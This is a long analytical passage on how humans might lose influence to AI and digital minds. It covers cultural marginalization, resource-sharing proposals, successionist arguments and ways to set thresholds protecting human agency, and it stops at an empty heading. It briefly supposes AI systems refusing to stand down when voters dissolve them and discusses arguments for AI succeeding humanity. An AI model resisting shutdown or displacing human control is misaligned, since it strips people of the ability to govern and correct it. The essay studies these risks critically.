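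In the last case, AI writes new novels in the tradition of Jane Austen and Rabindranath Tagore, AI critics review them, and living humans add nothing, though dead humans still have enormous influence. Living humans are in a position similar to that of the Romans after the western Roman Empire fell. Scholars in Europe went on writing in Latin for more than a thousand years, so Roman culture flourished in a sense, but no Roman had any say in it. Of the three cases, this one displaces the influence of living humans most completely, even though it preserves the most human culture.

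It matters why humans add nothing to culture. They might be able to write novels that others would read but choose to do something else. Or they might write constantly and never reach any readers. The first situation could lead to the second, because after a few generations without novelists, nobody might remember how to write a good novel.

### The case that this is ordinary change

Culture has always changed, and people have often mistaken change for loss. Plato has Socrates complain that writing will weaken people's memories. Printing put scribes out of work, and radio gave a few broadcasters a huge audience. Cultures also take much from outsiders. Japan adapted its writing from China, and few people consider this the end of Japanese culture. If AI is one more medium or one more outsider, the worry that it will marginalize humans looks like another case of mistaking change for loss.

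Critics can add that people are free to reject a chatbot's suggestions, and the decline of "delve" suggests that they will drop a habit they find embarrassing. Influence also doesn't depend on population size. Jamaica had about two million people when reggae spread around the world. A small human population could have just as much effect on a vast digital one, especially if digital minds had learned from human books.

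These are good reasons not to count every AI-written page as a loss, but they are less convincing as reassurance. Printing presses and radios carried what people wrote and said, while AI can also write the material and choose what to carry. Individual choice doesn't always protect what people value together. Each of those 52,000 chess players had good reason to use the software, but none of them chose for everyone to play the same openings. Reggae spread because foreigners enjoyed it and could buy the records. A small population can influence a larger one this way only if the larger one listens, and nobody knows whether digital minds would care about new human music.

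Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder form of cultural loss to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little sway over the states they live in. The comparison is imperfect, because these peoples lost land and lives to conquest, and many of their languages have lost most of their speakers. But it does show that a culture can be lively without having much influence outside itself.

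One way to tell ordinary change from marginalization is to ask what would happen if most people came to dislike an AI-made word, story or custom and stopped using it. In ordinary change, it would fade, at least from their own lives, as "delve" seems to have done in podcasts. If humans were culturally marginalized, it would continue much as before and they would still have to live with it. The ten-second rule fails this test unless lawmakers can change it.

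The test assumes people could come to dislike the thing. A population that got its news, friendship and entertainment from the same AI systems might never reject anything, because those systems had also shaped its tastes. Human cultures shape tastes too, so shaping tastes can't count as marginalization by itself. It becomes more worrying when people have nowhere else to hear an objection, or when someone who objects can't reach anybody.

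The test also has to apply to people in general. If only a few employees of AI companies could make a custom disappear, almost everyone else would have lost their influence over culture to a human oligarchy, much as they could lose economic power to the owners of the machines.

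## Whether a small share is a loss when everyone is rich

Humans could lose their jobs, their bargaining power and their audiences and still be far richer than anyone is today. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between humans and digital minds rests on that possibility. They compare three ways of dividing the world's future resources. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to digital minds, and policy C gives 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans.

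The digital minds in this comparison are super-beneficiaries, so a simple utilitarian would think C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom add that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically wealthy. The first figure follows from the division. The second depends on how much people gain from each extra unit of resources, and Shulman and Bostrom don't say what they assume about that.

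### Testing the 90% claim

Set today's total resources at 1 and call the future total *R*. Humans get *R* under policy A and *R*/10,000 under policy C. Three simple rules for turning resources *r* into value *v* give very different answers:

- Linear value, *v* = *r*, means that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Policy C is then worth 0.01% of policy A, however large *R* is.
- Logarithmic value, *v* = log₁₀ *r*, means that each tenfold increase is worth the same. Policy C is worth (log₁₀ *R* − 4)/log₁₀ *R* of policy A, which reaches 90% only when *R* is 10⁴⁰.
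- Bounded value, *v* = 1 − 1/*r*, has a ceiling of 1 that no amount of resources can pass. Ten times today's resources already bring 90% of the maximum, so policy C reaches 90% of policy A when *R* is about 10⁵.

| Total resources *R* | What humans get under C | C as a share of A, linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 (the same as today) | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁵ | 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 90% |
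| 10⁹ | 100,000 | 0.01% | 56% | Over 99.99% |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 0.01% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ | 0.01% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The last two rules give today's resources a value of zero, so they measure people's gains over the present. Policy C therefore scores zero on both in the first row.

*R* could plausibly become very large. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a billionfold increase in energy as an example of what the solar system might offer. Nesov's LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each had a hundred billion stars and each star offered the same billionfold gain, *R* would be a little under 10³⁰. On the logarithmic rule, policy C would then be worth about 87% of policy A. These inputs are very rough, but a ten-thousandfold error in *R* in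 either direction would only change this to 85% or 88%.

The claim is nearly right on a logarithmic view, but only if we count every star anyone could ever reach. If we count only the solar system, humans would get a little over half the value they could have had. The claim is easily true on the bounded view and clearly false on the linear view.

Different people will find different rules natural. Surveys suggest that satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of income, though they don't cover people a billion times richer than us. Someone who wants health, a pleasant home and time with friends probably has bounded values, because there is only so much of these to buy. Values are close to linear for a person who wants as many happy human lives as possible, since twice the resources could support twice as many people.

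The compromise works because a utilitarian has linear values and cares about the last 99.99% of resources, while most humans may care mainly about the first 0.01%. If humans had linear values too, neither side could gain except at the other's expense. A human with linear values would turn down a guarantee of policy C for a one-in-5,000 chance of policy A and policy B otherwise, because that gamble offers twice as many resources on average.

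All three rules also count only what humans have. If people care about their share for its own sake, or if a small share has effects of its own, policy C could be much worse than any of these percentages indicates.

### Why the share might matter

Nesov thinks people would lose most from a small share in the very long run. He expects AIs that care even slightly about humanity to keep it alive and comfortable, because this would take almost none of their resources. They would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to harm people for profit, the way factory farmers harm animals. Advanced technology would also take few resources for them to provide. Matter would remain scarce, and a given amount of it can do only so much computing.

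This limits what people can become. Only so much matter can collect around one star, and a mind spread over several stars has to wait years for signals to cross between them. People with a tiny allotment could therefore never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. Their stores would also run out sooner after the stars had burned out. If a full share could keep someone alive and thinking for a trillion years, a share 10,000 times smaller would last 100 million years. Nesov calls this outcome permanent disempowerment.

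The obvious reply is that 100 million years is so long that people who wanted ordinary lives in ordinary bodies would never run short, although a smaller stock would support fewer of them, or fewer generations. Nesov's argument applies most strongly to people who want to live for aeons or to think on a much larger scale. He includes them on purpose, because he uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds that grow out of human civilization, few of which may be biological. *Homo sapiens* as it is now would mostly never reach the ceiling he describes.

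Readers of the essay were more worried about the small share itself. One called it a fragile balance, in which AIs that cared slightly less would let humans die out and AIs that cared slightly more would share real power. Another argued that if AIs built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving Earth its sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for them as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants it. Nesov answered that countless causes compete for a billionaire's money, whereas humanity as a whole is hard to overlook and would take few resources to preserve. He seems right about the resources. But he also suggests that the way to preserve people with the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and rebuild them later, and most people who hope to survive don't have that in mind.

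Nesov argues that if building AGI soon means giving up nearly all of those galaxies, waiting even a thousand years would be a small loss by comparison. Humans would create nearly all the other risks in that time, and a world that could enforce such a long pause could probably control them too. The loss would fall on the current generation, who might die before AI could extend their lives. Nesov accepts that some people may put people alive now first, but points out that few who say they do have arranged to have their bodies frozen.

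A second reason to care about the share is that small holders depend on the goodwill of large ones. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the gift came to $500,000 for everyone on Earth. An economy that doubled every few months could grow that much within several years, but everyone would have the money only because a few people had chosen to give it to them. The essay is therefore less concerned with poverty than with a static society in which the balance of power never changes.

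A somewhat larger share wouldn't stop humans from depending on whoever holds the rest. Raising the human share from 0.01% to 1% would make humans a hundred times richer, but whoever held the other 99% could still take it from them. A small holder's safety usually depends on the large ones having a reason to hold back. Liechtenstein is very rich and has about 40,000 people and no army, but it is safe because its neighbours would gain little by invading it and other countries would object. This is encouraging if many powers keep one another in check, but much less so if one power dominates.

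Some goods are also positional, meaning their value depends on how much one has compared with others. Shulman and Bostrom note that the pleasure people take in status or in power over others is inherently scarce, and growth can't give everyone a high rank. Growth can't create more original Vermeers either, and a population with 0.01% of the wealth would lose any auction for them.

Whether this matters depends on whom people compare themselves with. Chess computers have beaten the best humans since the 1990s, but people still compete for the world championship and admire whoever wins it. Humans could likewise keep caring about their rank among humans and ignore the digital minds above them. Digital minds might also have no interest in Vermeers or beaches. But if digital minds were their colleagues and friends, humans might find it harder to ignore being permanently at the bottom.

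The reason that seems hardest to address with wealth is that **people may want to rule their own future**. The usual reply is that freedom requires few resources. A population with 0.01% of a vast economy could own a planet, write its own laws and raise its children as it liked, and its members would be freer in their daily lives than most people in history.

This reply works for decisions that affect only humans, but many people also care about what happens elsewhere. If some digital minds ran simulations full of suffering creatures in another galaxy, humans with their own planet and parliament could do nothing about it. Shulman and Bostrom partly address this by suggesting that any compromise should include measures against producing extreme suffering efficiently, and nearly everyone has reason to want such measures. But humans who want a say in less terrible matters, such as which languages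 or kinds of art fill the galaxies, would need more influence than a small share brings.

### The dispute over owning galaxies

In 2026 people argued about a similar question concerning shares within humanity. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a scenario in *AI 2040* that it recommends rather than predicts. The United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Everyone receives a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. He says the team moved its ideas about space to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

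The epilogue became controversial anyway. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical LessWrong post, it distributes claims to space resources widely and lets people trade them for assets on Earth. The wealthy buy up other people's galaxies, and the rest become a permanent underclass, though a rich one by today's standards. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable downside of an otherwise wonderful outcome.

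The critic mainly objects that wealth could determine how long people live. Energy can keep a mind running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Making a mansion bigger soon adds little, but each extra year of life may be worth as much as the one before. On this view, the permanent underclass would die roughly a thousand times sooner than the galaxy-owners because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

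How bad this is depends on the same rules as before. On the rough numbers above, one galaxy would give a single person about 10³⁰ times today's average resources. On the linear rule, that person is 0.1% as well off as the owner of a thousand galaxies, but on the logarithmic rule they are about 91% as well off. The critic is arguing for valuing years of life linearly, and many people would probably accept that at least for the next thousand years. It is harder to judge the difference between a trillion years and a quadrillion.

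The critic also makes two points that don't depend on the distant future. People still die of poverty in rich countries, from untreated illness or homelessness, and poverty may kill people in other ways in a richer world. And if people expect their wealth at AGI to fix their position permanently, they have a strong incentive to take as much as possible now and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The epilogue tries to correct for this by reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the critic thinks people could easily game that rule.

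To prevent a permanent underclass, the critic suggests that nobody should be able to sell their share, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery. This is meant to avoid what happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave ordinary people vouchers for state companies, most sold them cheaply, and a few buyers ended up in control. Another suggestion is to allocate only the first thousand light-years now and leave each later shell of space to a future competition or civic process. One reader objected that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves, and the critic replied that the rules could treat clones as one person.

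In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors replied that in practice humans should mostly hand such questions to AIs wise enough to solve them, and that the epilogue only sketches what a solution might look like. The author conceded that making AIs that wise could be very hard, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The supplement also addresses some of the criticism. According to the critic, it raises concerns about people jockeying for position, discusses a possible waiting period before anyone may sell, and suggests the possibility of releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

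A reader in the same discussion doubted that many people would sell, because each person would own about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The comparison with Russia does look weak here, because Russians sold their vouchers when they were poor and needed cash, and people with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would not need it. But someone with no interest in distant galaxies might sell their share for very little, however rich they were. The buyers would also not have to be human, as they were in Russia. If AIs could own property, humans might begin with every galaxy and trade their way down to a tiny share.

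Others think the argument is beside the point. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander jokes that the worst case under a human oligarchy is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen thinks that expecting today's shares to buy galaxies after superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. *Dos Capital* lists the conditions needed for ownership to concentrate as people fear, including that property claims hold forever at any scale and that humans keep investing sensibly when machines can outthink them.

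These doubts are reasonable, and they weaken both sides of the dispute. A poor person's claim to one galaxy and a rich person's claim to a thousand both depend on enforcement, and *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* points out that even the rich can't be sure of keeping what only the state protects. The supplement suggests sending a superintelligent guard with every space probe, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops. Such guards could protect a fair division as reliably as an unfair one, so it matters a great deal how the galaxies are divided before the probes launch.

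### The case for succession

Most people in these disputes assume that humans ought to keep as much as they can. Successionists disagree and think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to succeed humanity.

Some people openly accept that machines may replace humanity. Moravec, who called intelligent machines our mind children, later wrote in his book *Robot* that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has said that we should "prepare for, but not fear," the succession from humanity to AI. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if we could make artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, reportedly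 holds a similar view. Elon Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

Sutton's argument is mostly a prediction. He argues that no single authority governs humanity, so nobody can stop everyone from building AI. He expects researchers to eventually figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level. The most intelligent agents will then tend to gain resources and power. He thinks we can choose to see these agents as our offspring and be proud of them.

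The moral argument has more force, and Shulman and Bostrom supply much of it without accepting the conclusion. They discuss the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If that is right, being made of flesh gives humans no special claim. The next step is that digital minds could live far better than we do. Evolution shaped human feelings to help us reproduce, not to make us happy. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can improve its prospects by a comparable amount, so pain may have become more intense than pleasure. Boredom and tolerance also dull our pleasures. A designed mind could do without these limits, and it could be kind and wise from the start, whereas humans take decades to become slightly less selfish.

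If so, any resources that go to a human could have produced much more happiness elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom observe that on many views that value creating good new lives, failing to fill the future with such minds would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who has watched a relative die slowly of dementia may struggle to say why there should continue to be new creatures like us if there could be ones that never suffer like that.

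One reply is that this supports giving digital minds almost everything, but not everything. Policy C already delivers 99.99% of what the utilitarian wants. A determined successionist could answer that 0.01% of 10³⁰ is still an enormous amount of happiness to sacrifice for one species, but would have to be almost certain of being right. Shulman and Bostrom think that, under moral uncertainty, setting aside something for existing humans is more plausible, even for someone who believes that digital minds would probably make better use of it.

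Another reply is that we owe nothing to beings who don't exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If he is right, we do no wrong by never creating super-beneficiaries, and we may wrong existing people by creating them. Nicholas Agar similarly argues that we have reason not to make beings who would have a dominant claim on everything we have. But applied strictly, Narveson's principle also means that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, and most of us think we do. A weaker version that gives extra weight to existing people is easier to accept, but it doesn't rule out succession if the gains are large enough.

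The moral argument also depends on the successors having experiences. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI that talks fluently about its joy feels any, so people who handed over the world for the sake of happier minds might leave it to machines with no inner life. That mistake would be permanent, while waiting until we understood consciousness better would do comparatively little harm. Sutton's argument about power doesn't resolve this problem, because the most intelligent agents needn't be the happiest or the kindest. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad, just as death is inevitable and we still try to put it off.

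### Being on the human side

Some people would object to succession even if they were sure that the successors would be happy. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that Shulman and Bostrom cite. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth, study us fairly and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that if a human agreed with them and offered to help, the natural question would be "Which side are you on?" In his view, humans may defend themselves without first proving that they matter more to the universe.

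But racists ask the same question about race. Williams replied that racists usually defend their loyalty with false claims about the people they despise, while loyalty to humans doesn't require any claim that humans are superior. This reply helps, but not enough, because someone who favoured their own race without any false beliefs about other races could still be doing wrong. It seems better to look at what the loyalty is supposed to justify. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons while other children go without, but she may not steal from those children to pay for them.

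On that standard, humans may refuse to die out to benefit happier minds, and they may keep enough to live well and govern themselves. Loyalty would give much weaker support to policy A, which leaves nothing for digital minds that already exist. Loyalty also does little to settle how much more than "enough" humans may insist on, especially if they want more only to live for a quadrillion years instead of a trillion.

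If humans are justified in favouring their own kind, digital minds could argue that they are too. Even if digital minds held 99.99% of everything, they could regard the last 0.01% as something their own members need.

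## Where a threshold could be drawn

Anyone who says that humans may keep "enough" will eventually have to specify how much that is, because nobody can show that a guarantee has been breached if it has no stated level. But every level looks arbitrary. Suppose humans are half of all minds and someone starts one more digital mind. That surely doesn't turn a human civilization into one that has replaced humans, and neither does the next one. The number of digital minds could grow to a quadrillion this way without any single addition marking the point of replacement.

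### The heap

Deciding where to draw the threshold is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, since revised), such an argument needs a scale with steps too small to seem to matter, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. "Replaced" fits if the position humans held is vague, like steering civilization, but not if it is being the majority, because one extra mind makes the difference at 50%.

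The argument also works in reverse. If we start with the quadrillion digital minds and delete them one at a time, humans still count as replaced when only one digital mind is left. Since the same reasoning implies both that humans are never replaced and that they always are, it isn't a good reason to reject a threshold. But it does show how people could lose something without noticing. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the example of a dieter who doesn't care what difference one chocolate makes to her weight. Someone deciding whether to hand one more task to a machine is in a similar position.

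Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and their answers suggest different ways to draft a guarantee.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think that a vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. On this view, drafters should leave a wide margin because they can't tell how close they are to the boundary. Most people find it hard to believe that a single grain of sand can turn a pile into a heap, but leaving a margin is good advice even if there is no exact boundary.

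Supervaluationists think that our use of a word allows many exact boundaries without selecting one, and that a claim is true only if it is true wherever the line is reasonably drawn. Drafters could then set an upper level, above which humans have kept their position on every reasonable reading, and a lower level, below which they have lost it on every reasonable reading, and let courts decide the cases in between. Or they could pick one boundary from the reasonable range and admit that they chose it.

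Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, so "humans have lost control" might be 0.3 true. That would suit a graded duty, where the others owe humans more help the further the human position falls. But there may be no single scale for measuring that fall. If two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. It is just as hard to say whether a rich population without votes is closer to replacement than a poor population that can vote.

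Contextualists think the boundary shifts with the person using the word. In Hans Kamp's version, what someone has already accepted affects what counts as true at the next step. This view is the most worrying for a permanent guarantee, because people who grew up when humans made a tenth of the important decisions may see nothing wrong with a twelfth, and their grandchildren may feel the same about a fifteenth. If each generation applies "replaced" by its own standards, perhaps none will ever conclude that it has been replaced. That is a strong reason to write down the starting level and its date.

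Lawmakers mostly deal with vague words by setting a precise threshold. In many countries people legally become adults at eighteen, though they mature gradually. Seventeen or twenty would work about as well, but four or sixty wouldn't, so the choice is arbitrary only within a range. The threshold is unfair to some mature seventeen-year-olds, but most people accept this because assessing everyone's maturity would be expensive and easy to abuse. Age works well because officials can check it, it is hard to fake, and it tracks maturity fairly closely. A guarantee against replacing humans could use the same method if there were a quantity that officials could check, that was hard to fake, and that tracked replacement fairly closely.

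### How conservationists draw lines

No single dead bird makes a species endangered, so conservationists have had to stipulate lines too. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, IUCN (2012), sets numerical criteria for the three threatened categories on its Red List. These are the criteria for the two worst:

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in numbers over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 80%, or 90% if the causes are reversible, understood and over | 50%, or 70% on the same condition |
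| B. Small range that is also, for example, fragmented and declining | Under 100 km² in extent, or under 10 km² occupied | Under 5,000 km² in extent, or under 500 km² occupied |
| C. Small population that is declining, either fast or with a risky structure | Under 250 mature individuals; "fast" means 25% in three years or one generation | Under 2,500; "fast" means 20% in five years or two generations |
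| D. Very small population | Under 50 mature individuals | Under 250 |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction in the wild | 50% within ten years or three generations | 20% within 20 years or five generations |

A species needs to meet only one criterion to be classified as threatened, and its worst result decides the category. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) compares this to emergency medicine, where doctors treat a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging them all. A guarantee for humans should probably work the same way, because an average would let great wealth hide the loss of self-government.

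IUCN concedes that its numerical thresholds have "no formal justification". Specialists settled on them through wide consultation, and IUCN has kept them unchanged since 2001, partly so that assessments from different years stay comparable. They still seem to work. In one test that Akçakaya and colleagues describe, assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one living, using data from before the extinction. They put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the living species in low-threat ones, although they often interpreted the same evidence differently. Nobody can test a threshold for human replacement this way, because there are no well-documented past cases.

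The IUCN's rules for moving species between categories would be easy to borrow. It moves a species to a worse category without delay, but to a better one only if the species has met none of the worse category's criteria for five years. Under a similar rule, restoring human powers for a month would not be enough to end a breach of the guarantee.

Criterion A can miss slow declines because it covers only a short period. A fall of 30% in three generations makes a species Vulnerable, the mildest threatened category. A species that lost 25% every three generations would never meet criterion A, but it would lose about 90% of its population in 24 generations, which for humans would be six or seven centuries. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that the Red List measures current extinction risk, so a species can be of Least Concern while severely depleted compared with its past. IUCN now measures that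 depletion separately, with the Green Status. A permanent guarantee would need a fixed baseline as well as a limit on the speed of loss.

None of the criteria would cover the ten billion humans in the opening case, because their numbers have grown. The closest category is Extinct in the Wild, which applies to a species that survives only in cultivation, in captivity or as a naturalized population well outside its past range. Père David's deer died out in China around 1900, but the species survived because an English duke kept a herd in his park. Even with a herd of ten thousand, it would still have been extinct in the wild, because the category depends on how the animals live, not how many there are.

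That makes it a promising model, but it is hard to say what the wild would be for humans, who have lived in surroundings of their own making for thousands of years. Perhaps captivity means someone else decides where you live, whether you have children and whether you eat. The ten billion run their own households, so they might not count as captive. The category also applies only when no wild population is left, so one free village would keep the rest of humanity out of it.

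### What language experts measure

Language death is a closer parallel, because a language can die while its speakers' descendants thrive. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), written by an expert group, lists nine factors: whether parents pass the language on, the number of speakers, their share of the community, the settings in which people use the language, its use in new settings and media, teaching materials, government policy, speakers' own attitudes, and the quality of existing records. Assessors grade each factor from 0 to 5, except the number of speakers, which they record as a count.

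The scale for settings is easy to adapt to decisions. The right-hand column is only an analogy:

| Grade | Where people use the language | What humans might decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Everywhere, for everything | Matters of every kind |
| 4 | In most settings, alongside another language | Most matters, jointly with digital minds |
| 3 | At home and for many purposes, but losing ground even there | Household matters, increasingly on a machine's advice |
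| 2 | In a few settings, often formal ones | Little, though they still sign documents and open parliaments |
| 1 | On rare occasions, among very few people | Almost nothing |
| 0 | Nowhere | Nothing |

The ten billion would be at about grade 3. The scale also has a grade for people who still perform the ceremonies of power but no longer hold it, a loss that a simple count of human signatures would not detect.

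New settings are a separate factor because a language can keep every use it ever had and still become irrelevant if schools, workplaces and television all use another one. Humans could likewise go on making every decision they make today while digital minds made all the new ones, and this would not show up in a count of the decisions humans had lost.

When UNESCO's experts assess whether a language is endangered, they consider the proportion of speakers within its community, not within the world. Only about one person in 20,000 is an Icelander, but that doesn't endanger Icelandic, because nearly everyone in Iceland speaks it. This suggests that measuring humans as a share of all minds uses the wrong denominator. The proportion of humans who take part in governing human affairs may be a more useful measure.

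The experts warn against using any factor alone and against adding up the grades. That advice suits a community deciding whether its language needs help, but it is a weak basis for a guarantee. Honest assessors can disagree about grades like "nearly all" and "very few", and a government accused of a breach could always point to the factors on which it did well.

### Shares in a company

Company law has an exact version of dilution. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth £10 each and Ada owns 10 of them. The directors then issue 900 new shares to other people. Ada's 10 shares are now 1% of the company instead of 10%. If the newcomers paid £10 a share, the company has £9,000 more and Ada's shares are still worth £100, so she has lost influence but no money. If they paid £1 a share, the company is worth £1,900 and her shares are worth £19.

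The UK's Companies Act 2006, in the part headed *A company's share capital*, normally requires a company issuing new ordinary shares to offer them first to existing holders, in proportion to what they own and on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. Ada could buy 90 of the 900 new shares and keep her 10%. At £10 a share that would cost £900, nine times what her stake is worth. With only £300, she could buy 30 and would end up with 4%.

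Shareholders can also vote to switch off the pre-emption right, and the listing rules in *UKLR 9.2 Pre-emption rights*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, have an exception for companies whose shareholders have done so. That takes three-quarters of the votes, so Ada couldn't stop it alone. Cripps' *Dilution of shares was unfair but not unfairly prejudicial* (2022), a law firm's note, explains that majority owners may also issue shares at a price or in a quantity that the minority can't afford, though a court may step in if their goal was simply to dilute.

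In the 2008 Scottish case *West Coast Capital (Lios) Ltd*, the judge thought that even an offer open to every shareholder could be unfair if the majority knew that the minority couldn't take it up. But motives are hard to prove. In a 2025 case before the Federal Court of Australia, a woman's 25% stakes in two companies had shrunk to almost nothing after she declined to join in their fund-raising. The parties disputed whether the directors had meant to dilute her stakes or had needed working capital.

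Humans with a right to keep their share of all minds would be in Ada's position without the £900. They could have more children whenever someone made more digital minds, but never fast enough to keep their share. A right to a proportion of new resources would be more useful, though only to people with something to invest. Under the principle in the Scottish case, it would be unfair to offer humans a right that everyone knew they couldn't use. A test of motive would protect them much less, because a company that makes a billion digital workers nearly always has a genuine commercial reason.

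Some shareholders have a protection that dilution can't weaken. The British government owns a single special share in Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, that lets it block certain sales and changes of control however many ordinary shares the company issues.

### Comparing the quantities

A guarantee should use a quantity that people can measure and can't easily game, and that still means something after enormous growth. The quantity also shouldn't depend on how anyone counts minds, since different counting rules can make the human share almost any size.

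| Quantity | Can people measure it? | How easy is it to game? | After enormous growth | Depends on counting minds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all minds | Only once they agree on what a mind is | Very easy, by copying or merging minds | Shrinks even if humans lose nothing | Completely |
| Share of resources | Roughly, at market prices | Fairly easy, since humans can own what they don't control | Brings humans more and more | No |
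| Fixed amount of resources | Well, in physical units | Harder, though quality could drop | Still feeds people, but buys less influence | No |
| Share of votes | Exactly | Very easy if anyone can make new voters, harder if humans hold a fixed block | Holds if the block is fixed | Only if each mind has a vote |
| Veto | Exactly, on paper | Fairly easy, by choosing what comes to a vote | Holds | No |
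| Share of key decisions that humans make | Poorly | Very easy, by giving humans many small decisions | Shrinks as decisions multiply | No |
| Key decisions that humans can reverse | Only by trying | Harder, if people really do try | Holds | No |

**Resources.** Fixed amounts of physical resources are easy to guarantee in a growing economy. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Promising ten billion people 10,000 watts each, roughly what an American uses, would take 100 trillion watts, five times today's total but less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The promise has to be per person, because each person's share of a fixed total would shrink as the population grew.

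A threshold also has to be in the right units. In 1850 Anishinaabe leaders on the upper Great Lakes signed treaties that gave the British Crown a vast territory in return for a yearly payment, which was supposed to rise if the land earned enough. The payment reached $4 a person in 1875 and stayed there for about 150 years, while the mines and forests made other people rich. A share of the revenue would have grown along with it. But even 0.01% of a vast economy could make humans very rich without giving them any say, so neither a fixed amount nor a share is enough to protect self-government.

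The sorites argument doesn't work where a single step matters, and voting rules create such steps. If a constitution requires three-quarters of the votes for any amendment, a human block of 26% can stop one and a block of 24% can't. Humans would lose more by falling from 26% to 24% than by falling from 24% to 4%. A threshold just above a quarter would not be arbitrary under that constitution, although the three-quarters rule itself would be.

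**Vetoes.** A veto can block new changes but can't undo earlier ones, so if humans gained one after losing control of the courts, it would mostly preserve that loss. It also matters how many people must agree to use it. In eighteenth-century Poland a single member of parliament could block everything, and neighbouring powers paid members to do so. A veto that required a majority vote of humans would be harder to buy, but no harder to influence through persuasion.

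A threshold could be based on the share of decisions humans make, but drafters would have to define a decision. If a city council takes 500 votes a year while software sets 50 million prices, humans make about one decision in 100,000. That share hardly matters if one of the council's votes is on whether to ban the software. Drafters could instead list the important subjects, such as war, the constitution, policing and the creation of new minds. But they would have to guess which subjects will matter in a thousand years, and drafters in 1800 would have left out the electricity supply.

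### An index of agency

One could also try to combine everything into a single number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper on the ways AI could bring about catastrophe, represents human agency on a scale from 0, where humans have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong and effective. Agency here means people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have it without supervising every action.

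Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the scale is neither calibrated nor a universal threshold, so a clause that set the line at 0.5 would have no definite meaning until someone decided how to measure it. They also leave open how influence is distributed among people, so a score of 0.5 might describe a world where everyone has some say or one where half of humanity rules the other half. As with the reddish patches, there may be no right way to weigh the power to challenge a decision against the power to set its aims.

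One definition of permanent human disempowerment requires that humans have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. It sets no numerical threshold. The chance of avoiding that outcome is treated as a separate quantity from the amount of influence people have now, and one can be high while the other is low. Occupied France had little say over its own affairs in 1942 but regained control within a few years. A population that still won every vote might have a lot of influence today but little chance of keeping it if its machine army would refuse to stand down when voters dissolved it.

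The chance of recovering from a crisis would be a risky target for a guarantee because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, it can fall when safety improves. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a mild crisis, from which humans would recover 90% of the time, and a separate 5% chance of a severe one, from which they would recover 20% of the time. The overall risk of permanent loss is then 5.5%, and the chance of recovery given a crisis of either kind is 72.5%. Preventing all the mild crises would reduce the overall risk to 4%, but it would also lower the chance of recovery to 20%, breaking a rule that recovery must stay above 50%.

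### Whether humans could take it back

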